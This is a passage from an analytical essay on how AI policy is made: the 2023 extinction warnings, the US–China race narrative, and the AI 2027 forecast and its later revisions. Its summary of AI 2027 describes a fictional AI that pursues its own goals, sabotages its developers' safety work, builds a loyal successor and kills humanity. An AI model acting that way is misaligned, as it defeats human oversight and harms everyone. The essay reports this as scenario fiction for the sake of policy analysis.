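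On this theory, lawmakers are less likely to take up a problem with no agreed solution, and early American AI policy supports that. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. Officials often mentioned ethics in general statements but seldom followed up with specific proposals. Most of the events and statistics they cited concerned economic benefits or rivalry with other countries. They made more concrete proposals on privacy than on inequality, perhaps because privacy seems to have technical fixes.

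### Why uncertain officials turn to experts

Officials who do not understand a technical problem may not even know what their country's interests are. In the introduction to a journal issue on international cooperation, Haas (1992) argued that such officials turn to "epistemic communities", which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a goal.

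According to Haas, officials want these experts to explain causes rather than give the odds of a particular event. They want to know how a social or physical process works, how it interacts with others, and what would probably happen if they took a given action. Such an explanation is a causal story, though one that rests on expert analysis. If members of the network then gain positions in government, their view of the problem can become part of the institution. Contributors to the same journal issue traced the influence of such networks on nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer.

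The theory has limits that matter for AI. One contributor, G. John Ikenberry, studied the economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War, and found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most later research for looking narrowly at groups of scientists. AI experts also disagree about causes and about what counts as evidence, so a minister who wants expert advice has to choose between networks of experts. The columnist who traced a RAND report's footnotes back to a few philosophers and their institutes had found something close to one of these networks.

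Experts seem to have most influence before the parties have taken sides. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. At first, legislators from both parties often compromised, partly because they deferred to non-partisan experts. Compromise became harder once AI became tied to issues the parties already disagreed on, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from soft measures to stronger regulation.

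### The demand for a single number

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions too strong for the evidence. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which tells the US Congress how a bill would change the federal deficit. In 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health care law and a companion bill would together cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Predictions like this depend on how millions of people, employers and insurers will react. The economist Alan Auerbach wrote of similar estimates for tax changes that an honest analyst could often have reported half the figure, or twice as much. The press nonetheless largely treated the $138 billion as a fact.

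Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Manski in 2010 that he expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office's official predictions included uncertainty. That was only his prediction, and Manski finds little evidence that people in general cannot cope with uncertainty, though individuals vary a great deal. Climate scientists routinely publish ranges, and van der Bles and colleagues found in experiments that numerical ranges reduced trust in official figures only slightly. Manski proposes that the budget office give Congress a low and a high estimate for each bill.

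When Congress has one trusted forecaster, it can at least agree on a number. AI has no equivalent of the Congressional Budget Office, so analysts with different assumptions report contradictory results, each as if they were certain. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes". Lawmakers who want a single number can pick whichever one suits them. They can also repeat a number that has lost its context, such as the claim that 47% of jobs would disappear.

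### The experiment on state legislators

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment that tested whether stories about AI attract American lawmakers' attention. The obvious expectation, according to Schiff and Schiff, was that legislators would rely on technical information for such a complex subject. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021 and invited them to a webinar on AI policy.

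Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Two contained a narrative, two contained expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls, giving only some background about the think tank. In each pair, one email stressed technological competition and the other stressed ethics. The competition narrative described the growing rivalry between the United States and China, while the ethics narrative told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

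Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control, and narratives by 34%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that narratives were just as effective as expert information. The ethical and economic versions were also equally effective, among both Republicans and Democrats. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did states with less experience of AI policy.

The percentages are relative to the control group, so they don't show how many offices responded. The number may well have been small, since Jacobson and colleagues emailed their survey to 7,355 legislators soon afterwards and about 2% took it.

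The experiment varied whether an email contained a narrative, but not how confident it sounded, so it can't isolate the effect of confidence. The Williams email described one past event, so it is more like the vivid cases in the experiments on stories and memory than a forecast. The result therefore supports only part of the usual explanation for why confident narratives win, since legislators respond to stories but respond about as much to facts.

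The experiment also measured engagement, and a legislator who clicks on a link may still vote against the bill. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in which lobbyists gave legislators in two states expert information about policy. It had no detectable effect on the legislators' public positions, but the same information did when it came from a legislative staffer. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on four bills each, chosen at random from a list of 16, and they became more likely to cosponsor those bills. Zelizer was working for a group of legislators, so he too came from inside the institution. Who delivers a message may matter more than how it is written, as the rival explanation based on standing suggests.

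Some evidence from other subjects suggests that a personal story helps to get an email read. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials that measured attention among legislators who had taken an interest in addiction. Some of the emails added a story to a fact sheet.

### Which arguments about AI does Congress pick up?

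Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied which ways of presenting AI spread from the public to Congress. He collected 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. He sorted them by whether they mentioned innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition with other countries, then tested whether one group's busy weeks were also busy for another.

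Members of Congress normally posted 6.66 messages about AI per week. In weeks when public messages rose by one standard deviation, members posted about 1.5 more, an increase of 22%. Their messages about innovation rose by 20%. The increases for ethics (13%) and competition (4%) could be due to chance. When Congress posted more, public messages rose by only about 2%.

Over the period, ethics nonetheless rose from almost none of Congress's messages about AI to about half, and competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. Members must have got these concerns mostly from somewhere other than the Twitter public, perhaps from academics, campaigners and security officials. This fits Haas's account better than the idea that politicians simply follow a popular story.

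The study is correlational, and some outside event may have prompted both the public and Congress to post. People who use the hashtag for AI are also unlikely to be typical voters. All of these data come from before ChatGPT, when few voters had an opinion about AI.

### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They were firmer about the remedy than about the danger. They expressed their worst fears as questions, such as whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and did not estimate how likely those outcomes were. No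 leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He warned that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and as a solution he proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. OpenAI would have needed a licence. Congress did not create the agency.

The statement on extinction followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it with the signatures of leading AI scientists and company heads. In one sentence, the signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. They did not explain how or when extinction might happen, or what governments should do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi,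 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. Someone who believed that could have signed the statement without exaggerating. The statement was blunt, but it was not a confident narrative, because it had no causal story and did not present extinction as settled.

Governments responded quickly. In June 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first international AI Safety Summit. His government also directed its AI taskforce towards safety and put the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth in charge. Shortly before the summit, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and Sunak said in a speech that only the developers of the most advanced models were testing them, and that even they did not fully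 understand them. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That wording is hedged, since it describes a possible harm without estimating how likely it is.

The vague statement of May did better than the precise letter of March, judged by what governments did next. Kingdon's theory may explain why. A pause would have been expensive for companies and hard to enforce across borders, so few politicians could have accepted it. The May statement left the solution open, so company heads who would never have supported a pause could sign it. Sunak could also propose his own solution, a summit, which served his aim of making Britain the home of global AI safety regulation.

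A sequence of events over eight months can't show that the statement caused the summit. ChatGPT had just shown millions of people what the technology could do, and the signatories had more standing in AI than almost anyone. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. His warning was at least as blunt as the 2023 statement, and he was more famous than the signatories, but no government called a summit. Confidence can't account for the difference, and timing seems to have mattered a great deal.

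Much of the response did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, France hosted the third summit in the series, the AI Action Summit. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), one of its five workstreams covered safety, together with trust and security. The others covered AI for the public good, jobs, culture and global governance. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. Both countries also renamed the AI safety institutes they had set up after Bletchley to test advanced models. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

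The institutes survived under their new names, as did an international scientific report led by Bengio and a commitment by sixteen companies, made at the second summit in Seoul, to publish their policies for handling dangerous capabilities. But the American measures were mainly executive actions, which the next president could undo without Congress. The political will had gone, although the evidence about the danger was no more reassuring than before.

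### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Many critics objected in 2023 that talk of extinction would distract people from harm AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called such talk fearmongering and asked people to discuss actual risks instead. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also thought exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. The committee thought catastrophic risks were less likely than nearer ones but could not be ruled out.

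Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated various harms. The table compares those who read about the threat to humanity with the control group.

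| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (uncertain) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (no clear effect) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (no clear effect) |

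"Uncertain" here means that the result could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for how many things they had tested.

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the impact rating fell, in the May experiment, and it did not fall again in the larger June experiment. Even after reading five headlines about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, and more likely to cause it, than existential harm. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that such stories raise concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

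This is strong evidence about individuals, but the critics also worried about institutions. Someone filling in a survey can raise every rating, while a parliament has limited time and a research agency has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction stories affect agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible.

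The competition for space on the agenda is easier to see at summits. Bletchley concentrated on the most advanced models, while Paris added work and culture, which left less room for safety. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes separate tracks, including a core track on the safety of advanced AI for the countries and companies that develop it. This would reduce the conflict, though ministers would still have to choose which sessions to attend. But one agenda can also cover both kinds of harm, as Biden's order did by addressing discrimination, privacy and work as well as dangerous capabilities.

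Extinction warnings may also have less effect on the public than either their supporters or their critics assume. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot see how the story involves them personally. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more readily when the subject was lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they have a practical interest in which message works, but their result agrees with the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Governments nevertheless put extinction on the agenda of an international summit in 2023, most likely because officials were listening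 to scientists and company heads more than to voters.

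## How did the race with China become an argument for speed?

American officials and AI companies often tell lawmakers that the United States is racing China to build the most powerful AI, that only one country can win, and that speed must therefore come first. This short argument gives busy politicians both a problem and a remedy.

The argument has four premises: the race has a finish line, the American lead is small, the winner keeps its advantage, and rules slow the leader down. The case for speed is weaker if any of them is false. A country with a large lead, for example, can stop to test its models and still be ahead. The argument also assumes that China is trying to win the same race, but people who tell the story rarely defend that assumption.

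### How the story reached the White House

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

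The Biden administration took the race story more seriously. Some of its officials believed that the first country to build AGI might dominate the others permanently, and in October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. The research groups that shaped its thinking included RAND and a centre at Georgetown University, which both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worries about global catastrophes. So both people who feared AI and people who sold it helped spread the race story.

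On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors sold its shares. A Chinese company had produced a strong model, apparently at low cost, and many investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed.

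David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that DeepSeek's R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 was good evidence of competition, but it did not show that the order had slowed anyone down. It also cannot explain why Trump revoked the order, because he did so on the day DeepSeek released the model.

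In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. It wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was at best on par with several American models, but that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". There was evidence for both claims. OpenAI also asserted that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". It did not estimate how much difference the copyrighted material would make. It also asked for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, faster permits for power lines, and tax credits. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek became well known.

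The government adopted the same language in July. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover, and its introduction compares it to the space race. Officials knew by then that Chinese models were catching up. They asserted that whichever country had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan called for agencies to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres and discourage state AI laws. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, objected that without knowing where the race was going, it would be hard to say when the United States had won.

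Congress was already considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the many different laws that states were writing would let China get ahead. Both parties accepted the idea of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win too. The Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December, Trump issued an executive order that tried to override state AI laws without Congress.

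### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the comparison with the space race fails because AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. The two law professors expect the United States and China to keep overtaking each other, as rivals do with weapons. They argue that a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival, through conquest or a threat of annihilation, and they think politicians who want that should say so openly.

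Trump's advisers have disagreed about what winning the race means. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. For Sacks, winning meant the world running on American technology. That is a contest for market share, and a country can lead it for years without the contest ever ending.

Superintelligence is the most plausible finish line for the race, because a country that had it might be able to disarm its rivals. But Arbel and Tokson warn that a rival that expected this might attack first, and that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe.

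### How large is the American lead?

The size of the American lead over China depends on whether one compares models or computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), published nearly three months before the plan, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would still have far more computing power. In November 2026 Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* put the American lead in models at nine months, up from three to six months. That is one commentator's estimate, but a nine-month lead would be small in most industries.

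The gap in computing power is much larger. The research group Epoch AI used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and projects that it will remain far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's, while *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts data centres of every kind.

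| What is compared | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity of one leading site (Colossus 2 = 100) | 100 | About 7 (Horinger) |
| Total computing power of the chips a leading company makes (Nvidia = 100) | 100 | About 4 (Huawei) |
| Power capacity of all data centres in 2026 | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts |

China does best on the last measure, but that measure includes data centres not used for AI and doesn't show how efficient their chips are. China's electricity supply could help it catch up (Tian and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*), but it also needs the chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire 2028 domestic supply of the fast memory its chips need, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

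These figures are uncertain and incomplete. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of Chinese data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, and Huawei's output doesn't include the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in or rented abroad. Still, only very large errors could close a gap like the one in chip production. People can make the lead sound small by citing models or large by citing chips.

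OpenAI wanted fewer rules because the US lead over China was narrowing, while Trump wanted fewer because the country was ahead. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". If a small lead and a large lead are both reasons to hurry, the argument for speed doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

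### Would the winner keep its advantage?

So far, leads in AI have not lasted. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release itself that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies did this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

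Some technological leads do last. For decades, other countries have failed to match the West's stealth aircraft or the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to factories and manufacturing know-how, which are much harder to copy than software. If they are right, America's advantage in chips is probably more durable than its advantage in software.

OpenAI states in its submission that a model's intelligence is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, a country with ten times its rival's computing power would have a lead in model intelligence that stays the same size if both countries multiply their computing power by a hundred. But OpenAI also claims that each equal gain in intelligence is worth far more than the last, so even a constant lead could bring growing rewards.

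The best argument for a permanent lead is recursive self-improvement, because a country that starts six months early might never be caught. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because returns usually diminish and shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the process. They may be right, but experts lack a clear framework for predicting how self-improvement would go, so neither side can be confident.

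### Do rules slow the leader?

Some rules certainly cause delays. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order that would have let AI companies voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models, to find security flaws before release. The draft stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

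Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, accept that a 90-day window before release is a real drawback when models improve so fast, though they think the protection is worth the delay. Ninety days would be a third of a nine-month lead. But a review before release mainly delays customers' access, and the company can train its next model in the meantime. Biden's order did not stop American companies from leading either, and OpenAI released o1 while it was in force.

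Whether an American rule helps China also depends on the rules Chinese companies face. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China was strengthening its own oversight of AI and wanted to cooperate on safety. American companies therefore cannot assume that every restriction at home gives their Chinese rivals an advantage.

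### Is China running the same race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against the race story in a 2025 paper. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the story of the United States and China racing for supremacy began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. He argues that a race needs more than one participant, and that almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the story is in the West. Many of them stand to gain from it through investments or looser rules. He does see a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

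Chinese policy documents support much of this. The government's main AI plan, AI+, aims to spread AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer found no sign that the government was gathering the country's computing power in one place, as a large state project to build AGI would require.

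There is evidence on the other side too. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, though Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A government could also hide its aims or change them. The critics' evidence is less independent than it looks, because the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The word "fiction" fits the claim that Beijing is sprinting towards superintelligence, but not the ordinary rivalry over technology and trade, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept is real.

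Telling the story could also help make it true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. One researcher was in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. The researcher told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

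### The strongest case for racing

The case for racing doesn't depend on China racing today. China might start, and if self-improving AI made a Chinese lead of a few months permanent, the United States could never catch up. Altman and Amodei both argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which rejects the argument. A country that is well ahead can also use some of its lead time to work on safety, which a country level with its rival cannot do.

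The race with China is a serious argument, but it supports restricting China's chips better than it supports cutting American rules. Chip controls slow China without making any American model less safe. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* defends the controls by arguing that they are really about who gets advanced AI. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Trump administration has nonetheless allowed H200 sales under certain conditions. Sacks thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own.

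### Did the story change policy?

Part of the story spread because it was true. Chinese models were close behind, and DeepSeek showed this to people who had not been paying attention. But this doesn't explain why the government adopted the idea of a race with a finish line when RAND had already published a more careful account that assessed models and chips separately.

Standing, timing and promotion explain much more. Altman's story in 2017 was as confident as OpenAI's in 2025, but in 2017 OpenAI was little known and he had no DeepSeek to point to. By 2025 OpenAI had more than 400 million users, and the White House was asking for proposals. Promoters also spent heavily. The head of Scale AI, a company with military contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war", and in August 2025 one of OpenAI's founders and the investment firm Andreessen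 Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. But a confident story with rich backers and good timing could still lose, as it did when the Senate almost unanimously rejected the ban on state laws.

The evidence suggests that the race story mostly justified choices to deregulate that people had already made. Trump revoked Biden's order before anyone could have learned much from R1, and OpenAI wanted its copyright policy before it was worried about DeepSeek. The two administrations also told much the same story about the race, but Biden's officials tried to keep chips from China while Trump's allowed some sales.

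The 2022 chip controls are the strongest example of a policy that the story may have changed. They cost American chipmakers sales in a huge market, so the industry's interests don't explain them, but officials who believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate had a reason to accept that cost. It is harder to tell whether the story led to the cancellation of the May 2026 order. Sacks called Trump that morning, reportedly to pass on the industry's fear that voluntary reviews would become compulsory and give China the lead. Another source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Twelve days later the White House released a version of the order anyway, still relying on voluntary testing.

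## What happened to the forecast called AI 2027?

AI 2027, one of the best-known stories about the AI race with China, came from people who wanted to slow the race down. The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone by 2030. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it. In January 2026 newspapers reported that its lead author had pushed back the forecast date for humanity's destruction. Ten months later the authors announced that 2027 looked likely after all.

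### The scenario and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) narrates the future month by month in the present tense. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo wrote reports at OpenAI on how a race to AGI might unfold, and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded a policy group in Washington, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

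In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI models that are good at AI research. By early 2026 the models speed up the company's progress on training methods by 50%, and by January 2027 they triple its pace. China steals one of the models, which makes the race closer. The models improve faster and faster until OpenBrain's researchers see signs that the latest one has goals of its own and is sabotaging their safety work. Somebody leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

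In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the AI. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the United States and China hand their factories and much of their government to AI because each fears falling behind. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to develop a safer way of building AI. The method works, though the company has too little time to be sure of it.

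The AI 2027 team thought the race ending was more likely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said they wrote the second ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. They also tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic.

In the introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task impossible and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war. They say they depict one of many possible futures, and offer prizes for the best alternatives. They warn that the story is much less grounded after 2026, because from then on AI speeds up its own development, and that the leap from good programmer to superhuman AI could happen up to five times faster or slower than they describe. They also say the scenario is not a recommendation.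 Of the four ways to sound sure, they avoided claiming a high probability, but they put an exact year in the title and told most of the story as if it were happening.

### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 treated 2027 as roughly the most likely single year (the mode) for superhuman AI to arrive, not as a date by which it would probably arrive. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, can be years later than the mode because forecasts about new technology usually have a long tail of late dates.

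| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | – |

The year 2027 has a higher chance than any other, so it is the mode. The running total of the chances passes 50% during 2030, so 2030 is the median. There is an 80% chance that nothing arrives by the end of 2027. One newspaper could give this forecaster's date as 2027 and another as 2030, and both would be describing the same forecast.

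The invented numbers are close to Kokotajlo's real ones from the start of 2026. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2030, with about a 20% chance by the end of 2027.

A detailed story tends to show events happening sooner than its authors expect, because it leaves out delays that are each unlikely. The AI Futures Project's review of the reactions, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, gives a hypothetical example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would delay AI. A writer who picks the likelier outcome each time leaves out all three, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66%.

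*AI 2027* is set in that year partly because 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when he and Lifland began the first draft in January 2024. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but Lifland said that shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and the team still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year. He said the name drew more attention to the date than they had expected. He was glad that many readers came to think AI could arrive soon, but some fixed on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to find that it wasn't the median. When a sceptic posted *My AI predictions for 2027*, someone on the team replied that its members all expected a later date too. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's introduction to say that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

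### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of both men's median forecasts for when AGI would arrive, with AGI here meaning AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
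| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Earlier changes were much larger. Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2018 imply a median of around 2070, and Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060.

Lifland revised his forecast in July 2025 partly because critics had found mistakes. One of the team's methods extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and allowed each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. AI can then do tasks of any length within five years, whether it starts from one minute or one hour. Peter Johnson complained that the starting point mattered so little in the model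 that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The team admitted that this part of the model was quick and dirty, but still thought such acceleration was a real possibility.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

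The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would match top experts at everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The team calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

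This evidence is important but limited. It rests on one organisation's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The team's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%, and the team could not say with confidence why the model was wrong. Other forecasters remain more doubtful. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

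The team also scored the scenario against events. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%. Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI was speeding up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. The objection was fair, because the whole story depends on AI speeding up research. But if METR is right, this part of the forecast, the weakest in February, was ahead of schedule by November.

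### The "delay"

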